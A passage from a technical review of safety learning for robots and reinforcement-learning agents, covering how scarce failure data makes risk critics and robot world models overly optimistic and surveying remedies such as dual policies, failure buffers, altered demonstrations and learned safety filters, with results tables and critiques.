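An average over independent runs is unbiased, so these errors do not systematically overstate or understate the risk. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect noisy risk estimates, but not optimistic ones. They also apply to repeated runs from a single state, whereas most agents update each estimate using the network's own estimate for the next state. Yang and colleagues argue informally that the extra variance also occurs with this method, which they use in their experiments.

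### A second policy that breaks the rules

To address this, Yang and colleagues train a second policy, the *dual policy*, to break the safety rule as much as possible while staying close to the main policy. The algorithm keeps a running average of the share of states that the main policy's critic rates as feasible. When the share exceeds 0.95, the dual policy collects half the data; otherwise, the main policy collects all of it. The total number of samples stays the same. In plots of two navigation tasks, the main policy steers around the hazards, while the dual policy takes a similar route but cuts through them.

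The combined data no longer reflect how often the main policy would reach each state, so the algorithm corrects them by importance weighting. The exact weight for a state depends on how often each policy reaches it, which is too hard to calculate. Yang and colleagues approximate it from the one path on which the state appeared. They divide each action's probability under the main policy by its probability under the dual policy, then multiply these ratios along the path. If every action is 90% as likely under the main policy as under the dual policy, the weight shrinks to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, after 50 steps.

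To keep the weights from vanishing, the method limits the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the two policies to 5. This limit is generous, since a typical action at that divergence multiplies the weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, and ten such actions reduce it to around 10⁻²². Either the two policies usually stay much closer than the limit allows, or violations late in an episode get almost no weight.

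They tested the method on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety rules, such as avoiding hazards on the way to a goal or running below a speed limit. On average, it broke the rules less than any of the eight methods they compared it with, and its return (total reward per episode) nearly matched the highest. The most informative comparison is with the same algorithm without the dual policy. Cost here is the average number of rule-breaking steps per episode over the last tenth of training.

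| Task | Cost, without dual policy | Cost, with dual policy | Return, without | Return, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| SafetyHopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |

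Each figure averages five training runs, and some differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On PointPush, for instance, the standard deviations are 0.52 and 0.67. A simpler method that subtracts a penalty for violations had a slightly lower cost there, 0.38.

Yang and colleagues also measured the critic's errors, and these measurements are better evidence than the bound. On four navigation tasks, they took 100,000 states collected after training and compared the critic's estimates with what happened on the recorded paths. With the dual policy, the errors formed a narrow, symmetric peak around zero. Without it, they were much more spread out. In most tasks, the dual policy raised the share of violations in the replay buffer about tenfold, from a level nearly always below 1%.

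Both versions used the same number of samples on the same tasks, so the comparison is close to a fair test of the missing-data explanation, and the result supports it. The result doesn't show that one agent's errors grow as it becomes safer, which would take measurements at several points in training. The error distributions also pool all the states, so they can't be used to tell whether the critic improved most near failure. And on HalfCheetahVelocity, the agent without a dual policy broke no rules by the end, so the paradox doesn't always prevent an agent from becoming safe.

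The buffer in these experiments could hold two million steps, about the length of a whole training run, so few if any of the early violations can have dropped out, but safe data outnumbered them. This fits Lipton and colleagues' warning that keeping all past experience is not enough.

Too many violations can also do harm. Costs here are scaled so that a standard algorithm with no safety constraint has a cost of 1. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 reduced the average cost over eight tasks from 0.003 to 0.001, but lowering it to 0.5 raised the cost to 0.020. Yang and colleagues suggest that the data had moved too far from the main policy's own behaviour. Doubling the limit on KL divergence to 10 raised the cost to 0.060, mostly because of one task, CarPush, in which the agent also earned almost no reward.

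### Where deliberate violations are affordable

Breaking the rules on purpose in a simulator uses only computing time. Yang and colleagues designed their method for this setting, where the intermediate policies never run on a real robot and only the final one has to be safe. The simulator must then model violations accurately, which is the same difficulty as with simulated car crashes.

With real hardware, deliberate violations make sense if crashes are cheap, as they were for Gandhi and colleagues' hobby drones. For a car in traffic, or a robot that learns while working among people, using a dual policy would mean deliberately causing accidents. For such cases, Yang and colleagues point to methods in which the agent commits violations only inside a model of the environment.

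*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that learn entirely from a fixed log with few or no violations. Its example is a robot whose operators stop it whenever it is about to hit something. The last state in such a recording counts as safe because the robot has not touched the obstacle, but the robot may be moving too fast to stop in time by itself. An algorithm with no violations in its data will treat that state as being as safe as any other.

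Their method, PROCO, first trains a dynamics model on the log. A large language model then turns a plain-language description of the safety rule into a program that labels states as unsafe. Its instructions are to write a cautious program that also labels states close to the unsafe ones. PROCO checks the program against 100 real unsafe examples, so it did have some failure data in the main tests. It then runs the policy inside the dynamics model, starting from states in the log and adding noise to the actions. It keeps only the imagined paths that contain a violation and trains the critic on these and the log.

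Xue and colleagues tested this on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after removing every violation from the training data. They combined PROCO with three existing methods, and it worked best with one called FISOR. FISOR alone had an average cost of 10.70, where 1 or less counts as safe, and was safe on none of the tasks. With PROCO, the average cost fell to 0.60 and the agent was safe on 15 of the 17. But average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale set by the lowest and highest returns in the log. FISOR had probably earned some of its reward by breaking the rules, so part of that loss was unavoidable. On some tasks, though, the safe agent achieved almost nothing.

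PROCO was much safer than FISOR alone when the data contained few real violations. When the researchers restored all the real violations they had removed, choosing between the two became a trade-off between safety and reward. We would expect this if the imagined violations were making up for missing real ones.

A dynamics model trained on a log without violations has the same gap in coverage as the critic it is meant to help. PROCO limits the effect of this gap by keeping the imagined paths short. The cautious labels help because a path needs fewer steps to reach a state labelled unsafe. In the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn, longer imagined paths made the agent less safe.

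### Overestimating risk on purpose

A developer who can't get more examples of failure, real or imagined, can still try to make the critic err on the side of caution. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. They added a term to its training objective that raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the predicted risk of actions already in the data. The two effects roughly cancel if the policy acts much as it did when it collected the data, but if it favours actions that are rare in the data, the critic rates those actions as dangerous.

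Before each move, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks its predicted risk. If the risk is above a threshold, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. The threshold depends on the gap between the failure rate the developers allow and the rate in the previous round of training.

On five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing a block and a four-legged robot learning to walk, this method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The agents performed the tasks about as well or better. Even with the allowed failure rate set to zero, they still failed quite often at first, because the critic had not yet learned to recognize failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that some failures are unavoidable for an agent that learns about danger only from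 a signal that it has failed.

The extra term applies to states in the data, so it raises the critic's risk estimates for unfamiliar actions in familiar situations. It does not directly protect against errors in unfamiliar situations, where the critic's estimates may be wrong for every action. Overestimates of risk can also persist, because an agent that never tries an action wrongly rated as dangerous collects no evidence that the action is safe. In the experiments, agents with a lower allowed failure rate learned their tasks more slowly.

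The experiments count failures and do not compare the critic's predictions with the true risk. A critic that overestimated every risk could still keep failures low, so the results don't show that the risk estimates became more accurate. The critic also gets fewer examples of failure as the agent fails less often, so this remedy doesn't reverse the scarcity.

### Keeping and weighting the failures already in hand

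Lipton and colleagues' idea of storing dangerous states separately is still in use. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fall soon. Like Lipton and colleagues, they keep two buffers because a critic will forget old ways of failing once failures become rare. They draw 80% of each training batch from the unsafe buffer, rather than half.

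The mix inflates the critic's scores, so they need correcting before they can be used as probabilities. Suppose that 1% of the states an agent now visits lead to a fall. A critic trained on half-and-half batches would give a state with exactly that average risk a score of 50%, and one trained on Ju and colleagues' mix would give it close to 80%. The ranking of states can still be right, and a ranking with a well-chosen threshold may be enough for deciding when to step in.

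Ju and colleagues compared their critic with a fall predictor from earlier work. In tests on flat ground with random shoves, their critic rated 8.0% of unsafe cases as safe, against 16.8% for the other predictor, and gave warning about 30 steps (0.6 seconds) before a fall instead of 12 (0.24 seconds). It also raised more false alarms, 7.4% against 1.6%. Heavy sampling of unsafe data should produce this pattern. But Ju and colleagues also labeled the examples differently and combined the outputs of five networks, with more weight on the pessimistic ones, so the comparison can't show how much the separate buffers contributed.

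Sampling failures more often requires having some in the data, and sometimes there are very few. In *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (2026) used drone flight data with about 76 safe stretches for every unsafe one. Before training, they relabeled some safe stretches as "unsafe", mainly those in which the drone moved erratically.

This raised the monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, to 0.80, 17 percentage points above the best other way of rebalancing the data. On data from a walking robot in a forest, the gain was only 2.3 points. The method relies on erratic movement being a sign of danger, but the researchers note that a drone can fly smoothly and still be too close to an obstacle. The false labels won't teach the monitor to recognise that kind of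 danger.

### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

Every agent that rarely fails failed often earlier in training, and its training records contain those failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used such records to find the remaining weaknesses of a finished agent. In one task, the agent had to keep a simulated humanoid standing from various starting postures. After 300,000 training episodes, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a test of 10,000 random episodes has a 91% chance of finding no falls. Even a test as long as training would find none about 7% of the time.

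They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and information about the agent, such as how far it had trained. Most of the failures in the training data came from early agents. To test the finished agent, the method draws a batch of random starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. For the humanoid, this took a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, where a failure meant hitting a wall, it took 5 instead of 1,000. Allowing for differences between the five agents tested on each task, the median savings were 3,100-fold and 198-fold.

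The same network can help estimate how often an agent fails. Testers use it to run risky starting conditions more often than they naturally occur, then correct for this by importance weighting. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, random testing needed 510,000 humanoid episodes, and the guided method needed 15,000. Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so couldn't rank those, while the guided method chose an agent over three times as robust.

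The search only needs the predictor to rank starting conditions by risk, not to estimate the level of risk accurately. The predictor usually overestimates how often the finished agent will fail, because it learned mostly from weak agents. Old failures are therefore more useful for testing than for training a critic whose output has to be an accurate probability. Using them also adds no expense, provided that the early agents failed somewhere harmless.

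The predictor is useful only if the finished agent fails in ways that resemble the failures of its earlier versions. If training removed all the early weaknesses and left only new ones, the predictor would direct testers to the wrong places. A similar problem arose with a simpler method that Uesato and colleagues tried, which reruns the starting conditions that caused failures in training. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle all of those conditions but still failed from others. To guard against this, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

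## Robot world models that predict success for failing actions

A world model for a robot arm takes a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and generates a video of what would happen if the arm made them. Developers use these videos to test policies without running a real robot, to choose between plans, and to produce extra training data. Some safety filters also use them to block dangerous actions. All these uses require the model to predict failure for movements that would fail. But most robot recordings are demonstrations in which a person or a script completes the task, and researchers often discard failed attempts.

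### Fitting the data without using the action

Suppose every training recording that starts with a cup on a table shows the gripper closing on the cup and lifting it. A model can predict the rest of each video from the first image alone, so it may learn to ignore the gripper's movements. If it does, it will still show the cup going up when an engineer asks what happens if the gripper closes three centimetres to the left.

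Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, turn this into a proposition. Let x be the context (what the robot has seen so far, and its task), a the action, and y the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the data contain only one action for each context, so that a = π(x) for some function π. Then for any predictor f(x, a), some predictor that ignores the action fits the data equally well. To construct it, set

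h(x) = f(x, π(x)).

For every recorded example, h(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) = f(xᵢ, aᵢ), so the two predictors have the same training loss.

The proof does not depend on the outcomes. A log in which half the attempts fail also satisfies the assumption, provided each context appears with only one action. To rule out h, the data must include a second action from the same context that leads to a different result.

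A second proposition quantifies this. If the data contain a success and a failure from the same context, a model that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success. Predicting 50% minimizes its logistic loss on the pair, at log 2, or about 0.69, per example. If a tenth of all examples belong to such pairs, the model's average loss cannot fall below about 0.069, however long it trains. A model that uses the action can bring the loss on those pairs close to zero.

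Neither proposition shows that a trained network will ignore the action. A network trained on thousands of related scenes may learn how grippers and cups move in general and apply this to an action it has never seen in that context. The assumption of one action per context also holds literally in nearly every real dataset, including those that produce good models, because two camera images are almost never identical. In practice, it probably matters more how easily a network can guess the result from the scene alone, which is very easy when an expert always chooses the sensible action.

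### Six ways to make an action fail

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models make this error. They took recordings of a robot completing a task, kept the starting image, and altered the movements so that the attempt should fail. The robot might grip too weakly, let go too early, let the object slip while carrying it, shake on contact, tilt its wrist, or overshoot as it approached. Models that take written instructions instead of motor commands received a description of the same mistake.

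Trained annotators answered detailed questions about 906 generated videos, making 16,704 judgments. Yang and colleagues used these judgments to validate automated judges, which then scored 12 model configurations. The automated judges agreed with human experts on more than 85% of held-out examples. In the table, optimism is the percentage of failing actions for which the automated judges did not find that the model preserved the failure. Models with "GR1" in their names were trained further on successful demonstrations by the humanoid robot GR-1.

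| Model | Input | Tasks completed with normal actions (%) | Optimism with failing actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14 | 51.3 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 92 | 76.9 |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18 | 87.2 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 92 | 87.2 |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 68 | 82.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 54 | 84.6 |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76 | 69.2 |
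| Wan 2.1 | Text | 58 | 12.8 |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 92 | 43.6 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96 | 43.6 |
| WanX | Text | 70 | 53.8 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100 | 64.1 |

The two smaller DreamDojo models are the best evidence here for the missing-data explanation. Further training on successes made the smaller model much better at depicting completed tasks, but it also raised optimism from 51% to 77%. The larger model's optimism was 87% both before and after this training. All but one of the optimism scores are multiples of 1/39, so each probably comes from about 39 test cases, and a ten-point gap could easily be chance.

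The larger DreamDojo model completed only 18% of tasks when the actions were good, yet the judges rated it optimistic on 87% of the bad actions. This is probably because the judges compare the prediction for the altered action with the prediction for the original, so a model whose prediction barely changes can count as optimistic even if it rarely shows a completed task. The score therefore seems to combine a bias towards success with insensitivity to the action.

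Most of the text models were less optimistic, but their test was easier because a written instruction that describes a mistake reveals part of the answer. A model that receives motor commands has to infer that the grip is too weak. The 14-billion-parameter Cosmos model's optimism was 85% with commands and 69% with text. Wan 2.1 did best, though Yang and colleagues noticed in a pilot study that its videos were often too poor to show a recognisable success.

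Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, looked more closely at the line between success and failure. They ran the same policies in ordinary simulators and in seven world models, where the policies responded to generated images. They then picked pairs of similar scenes in which a policy succeeded less often in one than in the other in the ordinary simulator, for example because a basket had been moved. On RoboTwin, a collection of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the drop.

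Understating the change in success rate is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know how far a basket can move before the policy stops working, but it doesn't always mean the model is optimistic. A model that predicts failure in both scenes also understates the change, as does one that puts the drop a few centimetres too far along. Because the researchers chose places where the true success rate fell sharply, even a small mistake about where the drop occurs would produce a large error.

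### Rare states and small moving objects

Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that such errors arise mainly where the training data is sparse. Testing this required full control of the training data and a simulator to check predictions against, so they collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, ranging from walking robots to Atari games. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks. The data came from behaviour of mixed quality, including human play, so the experiment is about rare situations in general, not only failures missing from the data.

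The model made three types of error. It sometimes redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. It sometimes predicted much the same future regardless of the action. Its longer predictions included impossible events, such as the ball in *Pong* jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang found three signals that predict these errors without access to the true future. The model predicts compressed images, and the first signal is how much a prediction changes when it is decompressed and compressed again. The second is how much a prediction still shifts in the later steps of its generation. The third is how much the results differ when the model makes the same prediction several times from different random noise. Hansen and Wang divide all three by the amount of motion in the scene, which would otherwise inflate them. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal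 had a rank correlation of about 0.80 (in absolute value) with the model's actual error.

In four tasks, they also mapped the first signal against the positions the training data covered. The signal was highest where the data were thin, especially around the outer edge of those positions. This fits the coverage explanation, but a map like this can't show whether the signal is high because those positions are rare in the data or because they are harder to predict, since objects at the edge of a scene may also behave less predictably.

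The signals detect when a model's predictions are uncertain or unlike its training images. A model that shows the cup going up every time, in perfect detail, might trigger none of them. The 0.80 correlation also pools sequences from 200 tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of it.

Next, they used the first signal to choose what data to collect. The world model simulated several paths, and the agent took the one with the highest predicted error. For each of the ten tasks left out of training, they gathered 50 new trajectories this way, trained the model on them, and used it to plan actions. The table compares this with other ways of collecting 50 trajectories per task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

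| New data for the ten unseen tasks | Task score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| 50 trajectories of doing nothing | 0.163 |
| 50 trajectories of random actions | 0.228 |
| 50 trajectories chosen by predicted error | 0.325 |
| 50 trajectories by an expert policy | 0.362 |
| 50 trajectories of human play | 0.362 |

Choosing random actions without any model scored 0.118. Since every set had the same number of trajectories, the differences come from what the trajectories contained. The planner did worse with the random and idle trajectories than with no new data. Expert data and human play gave equal task scores, but the model trained on human play made more accurate predictions, probably because people at play encounter more situations than an expert does. Each score averages only three attempts per task, so small differences may not mean much. The robots were all simulated, and Hansen and Wang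 leave open whether the results would hold for much larger models or for real robots.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, came closer to a fair test of whether the error is caused by failures missing from the training data. They trained copies of one world model, Cosmos3 Nano, on different mixtures of simulated grasps. One copy trained only on successful grasps. For another, half of the training data was failed grasps, in which the gripper closed without securing the object. They then tracked points on each object and measured how far the predicted positions were from the true ones.

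On failed grasps of this kind, the mixed data reduced the average error by 18%, from 12.78 to 10.48 pixels. On successful grasps, the error rose slightly, from 7.09 to 7.33 pixels. So the lack of failures in the training data causes part of the error on failed grasps, but replacing half of the data with failures left more than four-fifths of that error.

Their other measurements point to causes besides the lack of failures in the training data. Before any of this extra training, Cosmos3 Nano had an average error of 9.44 pixels on clips involving failure and 8.67 on other clips, so it was bad at both. Of the five pretrained models they tested, the best had an error only 10.4% lower than repeating the first frame would give, and two did worse than repeating it. One likely reason is that the moving object takes up a small part of the picture. The training objective averages the error over the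 whole image, so wrongly predicting that a cup stays where it was adds little to the total.

Failed grasps also seem harder to predict. When Zhao and colleagues trained Cosmos3 Nano on a larger set in which nearly half the examples came from failed attempts, its error fell to 7.82 pixels on failure clips and 5.73 on the others, but the gap between the two grew from about 0.8 pixels to 2.1. The gap should have shrunk if a shortage of failure examples had been its only cause.

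### Altered demonstrations with verified outcomes

CureWM, the method Xu and colleagues propose, produces examples of different actions from the same starting point leading to different results, which are needed according to their second proposition. It keeps the first part of a successful demonstration and changes the rest using one of the six alterations from MiraBench, at several levels of severity. A simulator or a real robot carries out each altered version, and CureWM records whether the task succeeded. Developers then train an existing world model further on the results, without changing its design or its training objective.

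Carrying out the altered actions is essential because many still work. For the main experiment, CureWM produced 822 altered demonstrations, and 580 of them succeeded, so labelling them all as failures would have been wrong about 70% of the time.

That experiment used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, and a released model called Cosmos Policy. The model predicts a value for each planned action, which should be close to 1 if success is near and 0 if the attempt will fail. Xu and colleagues called the model optimistic when it gave a failing action a value above 0.5, and counted a false alarm when it gave a successful action 0.5 or less.

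Failures made up 300 of the 2,000 records in the official training data. Even so, the released model was optimistic about 79% of failing actions on tests from LIBERO-Goal, one of the benchmark's four task sets. It gave failing actions an average value of 0.601 and successful ones 0.603, so it was barely using the action. Sampling the 300 failures more often still left it optimistic about 78% of failing actions. We would expect this if the problem was a lack of contrasting actions from the same context rather than a lack of failures.

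The table compares CureWM with a baseline that had the same amount of further training on the official data alone. The ranking score is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each cell lists the baseline's result first, then CureWM's.

| Task set | Optimism (%) | Ranking score | False alarms (%) |
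|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6 → 30.2 | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0 → 38.0 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0 → 47.7 | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3 → 35.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9 → 37.4 | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4 → 59.4 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1 → 99.4 |

All the altered demonstrations used in training came from LIBERO-Goal. Three more training runs had optimism rates of 38%, 41% and 43% on LIBERO-Goal, so the 30% in the table is the best of four runs. The improvement partly carried over to LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object.

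The effect of the repair varied widely between types of mistake. For weak grips, the ranking score rose from 0.45 to 0.86, but for shaking on contact it stayed at about 0.5. Tilting the wrist accounts for roughly 70% of the extra false alarms on LIBERO-Goal. The repaired model wrongly predicted failure for 68% of the successful attempts with a tilted wrist, up from 35%, so it seems to have learned, in part, to predict failure from the tilt itself.

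The test favours CureWM somewhat because it uses the same six alterations as the training data. Most of the test cases also start from demonstrations in the official training set. On the 53 of 484 failures that don't, the released model was optimistic just 26% of the time, compared with 11% for CureWM. Perhaps much of the released model's optimism came from memorizing how particular demonstrations ended. But the 53 cases come from only three demonstrations, which may have been easier.

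Xu and colleagues also tried CureWM on a real robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down, using a video-generating world model called Ctrl-World. A prediction counted as optimistic if its final image was closer to a recording of success than to a recording of the actual failure. Over two rounds of testing, the baseline made optimistic predictions for 27 of 30 failing actions, compared with 10 for CureWM. The baseline had trained on 31 successful trajectories and CureWM on 145 of all kinds, so more data could explain some of the gain. But adding 24 successful altered demonstrations to the baseline's data did not reduce its optimistic predictions in the first round, which suggests that the failures in CureWM's training data mattered.

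Three people who didn't know which model had made each video then judged the predictions for the 15 failing actions in the first round. By majority vote, they saw success in 8 of the videos made before the repair and none of those made after it. The image comparison had counted 13 successes before the repair and 6 after. Both methods show that the repair helped, but the lower human counts suggest that the image comparison overstates how often the model predicts success. In the arm's training data, actions with three of the four alterations failed every time, so the model could do well on those by recognising the alteration, without learning how much of it the task can tolerate. Repairing the model on cups did not help it predict failures with cubes.

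### When lower optimism is only pessimism

On LIBERO-10, only 2.5% of predictions for failing actions were optimistic, but the model also predicted failure for 99% of the successful ones. It was rarely optimistic because it predicted failure for almost every action, which makes its predictions close to useless. The way the value is defined may be part of the reason. Its training target falls by 1% for each step that remains before success, so an action that will succeed in 70 steps has a target just below 0.5. Success is often far off in LIBERO-10 because its tasks are longer. This would explain the low values but not the ranking score, which shows that no threshold separated successes from failures.

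To show that a model's rate of optimism can be misleading on its own, Xu and colleagues trained a version that labelled every altered demonstration as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures in its training data, this model was optimistic only 10% of the time, compared with 17% for CureWM, but the average value it gave to successful actions dropped to 0.147.

A better measure is the value gap, the average value of successful actions minus the average value of failing ones. Lowering every prediction by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged. Xu and colleagues used it to compare failures from altered demonstrations with a policy's own failures. The released policy is good at these tasks, so they ran it 8,000 times to collect 238 failures. They trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, with the same number from each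 task. Both models also trained on the same 580 successful altered demonstrations, for the same number of steps.

| Extra training data | Optimism (%) | Value of failing actions | Value of successful actions | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (official data only) | 79.3 | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| 140 policy failures | 66.9 | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 altered-demonstration failures | 46.9 | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

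The policy failures reduced optimism by 12 points, but most of this change was general pessimism, because they lowered the values of successful actions almost as much as those of failing ones. The altered demonstrations lowered the values of failing actions by 0.131 and barely changed those of successful ones.

This result agrees with the theory, but the test favored the model that had trained on failed altered demonstrations, because all the test failures were of that kind. The other model, trained on policy failures, had also seen 580 altered demonstrations, all successful, which may have taught it that alterations are harmless. A fairer comparison would also test both models on new policy failures, which a developer is more likely to encounter in use.

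Xu and colleagues don't claim that the shared starting point explains the whole difference. The two sets also differed in what went wrong and when. More than 60% of the policy failures they collected came from two tasks. The selection gave both models the same number of failures from each task, but it could not make the policy's mistakes more varied.

### Failed actions that a robot should not copy

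Cosmos Policy uses one network both to predict what will happen and to choose the robot's actions, so further training to improve its predictions can also change its behaviour. On LIBERO, the robot's average success rate was 98.7% with the released model, 96.8% with the baseline and 96.6% with CureWM. Nearly all of the small loss therefore came from the further training itself.

The loss was much larger on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. After 5,000 training steps on altered grasping demonstrations, the robot opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28, and closed a double door in 23 of 30, down from 30. Neither task was in the altered data. After 20,000 steps, the scores had mostly recovered, to 26 and 29, but the model had lost about two-thirds of its gain in sensitivity to altered actions.

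One cause is that the training objective teaches the network to reproduce the actions in its data, including the ones that failed. Bansal and colleagues had the same problem when they added crashes to the training data of a driving network. Xu and colleagues switched off this part of the objective for failed attempts while still training the network to predict their results. At 5,000 steps, this raised the scores to 20 of 30 for the drawer and 30 of 30 for the door, but it also cut the difference in value between original and altered actions from 0.067 to 0.031. On LIBERO, the same change reduced this difference by a much smaller proportion, from 0.282 to 0.258.

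*FACT* (2026), by Peng, Liang and colleagues, builds this separation into the model. Many similar systems first generate a video of the future, then work out which actions would bring it about. Failed attempts are awkward training data for these systems because the video they learn to generate is also the goal they will pursue. FACT instead chooses an action first, then predicts the resulting video and progress on the task. When it trains on a failed attempt, it learns to predict the failed result and a lower value, but not to imitate the action.

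Peng and colleagues report that FACT improves as they add failures to its training data, and that it less often predicts success after a bad action. They tested it in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. FACT can also compare several possible actions and pick the one with the highest predicted value, but this kind of search tends to favor actions whose value the model overestimates. Xu and colleagues chose actions this way with their repaired model and found no clear improvement in task success.

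### Generating failures with a model that predicts them badly

Collecting verified failures takes a lot of work because someone has to carry out every altered action, which on real hardware means dropping real objects. Generating the failures with a world model would take less work, but the models that would benefit most from failure data also tend to predict success for actions that fail.

One way to address this is to generate failures in simulation. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses failures from disturbed simulations and from half-trained versions of the robot's policy. The disturbances cause coarse mistakes, such as knocked-over objects. A half-trained policy fails more subtly, for example by letting go slightly too soon, so it provides many examples near the boundary between success and failure.

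Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, use no recorded failures. They alter the actions in successful demonstrations, have the world model generate several videos for each altered action, and train it to favour the videos that score best. One score measures whether the robot's motion matches the action, and another measures whether the physics looks plausible. These scores can penalise a model whose videos don't follow the command, but they can't always determine the outcome. If the robot loosens its grip on a cup a little, the cup may slip or stay put, and a video of either outcome can match the action and look plausible. In CureWM, the robot or simulator performs the movement, so the outcome is observed.

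*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026), from Nvidia, uses recorded robot failures to generate videos of similar failures in new scenes. It first trains a world model on recordings of both successful and failed attempts. It then takes the robot's motion from a recorded failure and inserts it into a recording of a successful attempt. The world model starts from the successful scene and generates a video of what follows. In one example, a robot had dropped a reel of components outside a bin, and the generated video shows the same kind of drop with a different reel in a different position.

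Santhosh and colleagues use the generated videos to train a failure detector, which identifies from a recording whether something is going wrong. The videos therefore don't have to show what would really have happened. A realistic video of a falling reel is a good training example even if the real robot would have kept hold of the reel. Software and human reviewers label each video by what it shows, regardless of what the researchers intended, and discard any that are implausible or unclear.

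Training another world model on the same video could do harm, because the model would learn that this motion in this scene leads to a drop, which nobody has checked. Videos from a model that wrongly predicted success would be just as misleading, and they would also pass the review, because a coherent video of a success counts as usable. Labelling by appearance catches videos that don't show the intended failure, but it can't detect when a video differs from what would really happen.

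For the main test, the researchers had 66 real training episodes, including 29 failures. They combined the motion from 27 failures with two successful scenes each and generated two versions of every combination, making 108 videos. They kept 75 that showed a failure, and 69 of these showed the intended failure. So even after training on real failures, the model reproduced the intended failure in at most about two-thirds of its attempts.

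They then trained detectors with and without the 75 videos and tested them on real recordings from a separate session. The detector trained with generated data caught 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for the best detector trained only on real data. Average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks moments of failure above other moments, rose from 0.41 to 0.51. Successful episodes with a false alarm fell from 5 of 41 to none.

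It isn't clear how much of this gain, from 28 failures caught to 33, comes from the new scenes, because the two detectors also differed in their ratio of failure to non-failure examples. Among detectors trained only on real data, changing that ratio from one-to-one to one-to-five raised the number of failures caught from 21 to 28, which is a larger gain. The researchers also corrected some of the test labels after looking at false alarms. They scored every detector on the corrected labels, but revising labels in response to a detector's alarms may favour that detector.

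In a second study with three other tasks and two sizes of detector, the generated videos improved accuracy in five of six comparisons. The smaller detector's accuracy stayed at 58.5% when the task was to place a vial and a test tube in a rack. The larger detector reached only 54.1% on that task, even with the generated videos.

FailureGen reproduces known mistakes in more settings, but every failure it generates begins with a motion that some robot has already made. If no robot has ever knocked over the whole stack of reels, FailureGen has no recording of that motion to transfer.

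## Safety filters that depend on a learned model

A robot can also use a world model to check each action before carrying it out. A *safety filter* sits between the task policy, which proposes actions, and the motors. It passes most actions and replaces those it predicts will lead to failure. Engineers can build a filter from the equations of motion if they have them, but nobody has good equations for events such as sweets spilling out of an open bag. For these tasks, researchers therefore train filters on recorded images, which may contain few of the failures the filter has to predict.

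### From a proposed action to an override

At each time step, a typical filter works as follows.

1. An encoder compresses the camera images and the robot's joint positions into a list of numbers, the latent state z.
2. The task policy proposes an action.
3. The world model predicts the next latent state, z′.
4. A critic estimates the value V(z′). A positive value means that some sequence of actions can still avoid failure, and a negative value means that none can.
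5. If V(z′) is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise a separate safety policy, trained to stay as far from failure as it can, chooses the action.

The critic learns these values from the safety Bellman equation,

V(z) = min{ l(z), max V(z′) }.

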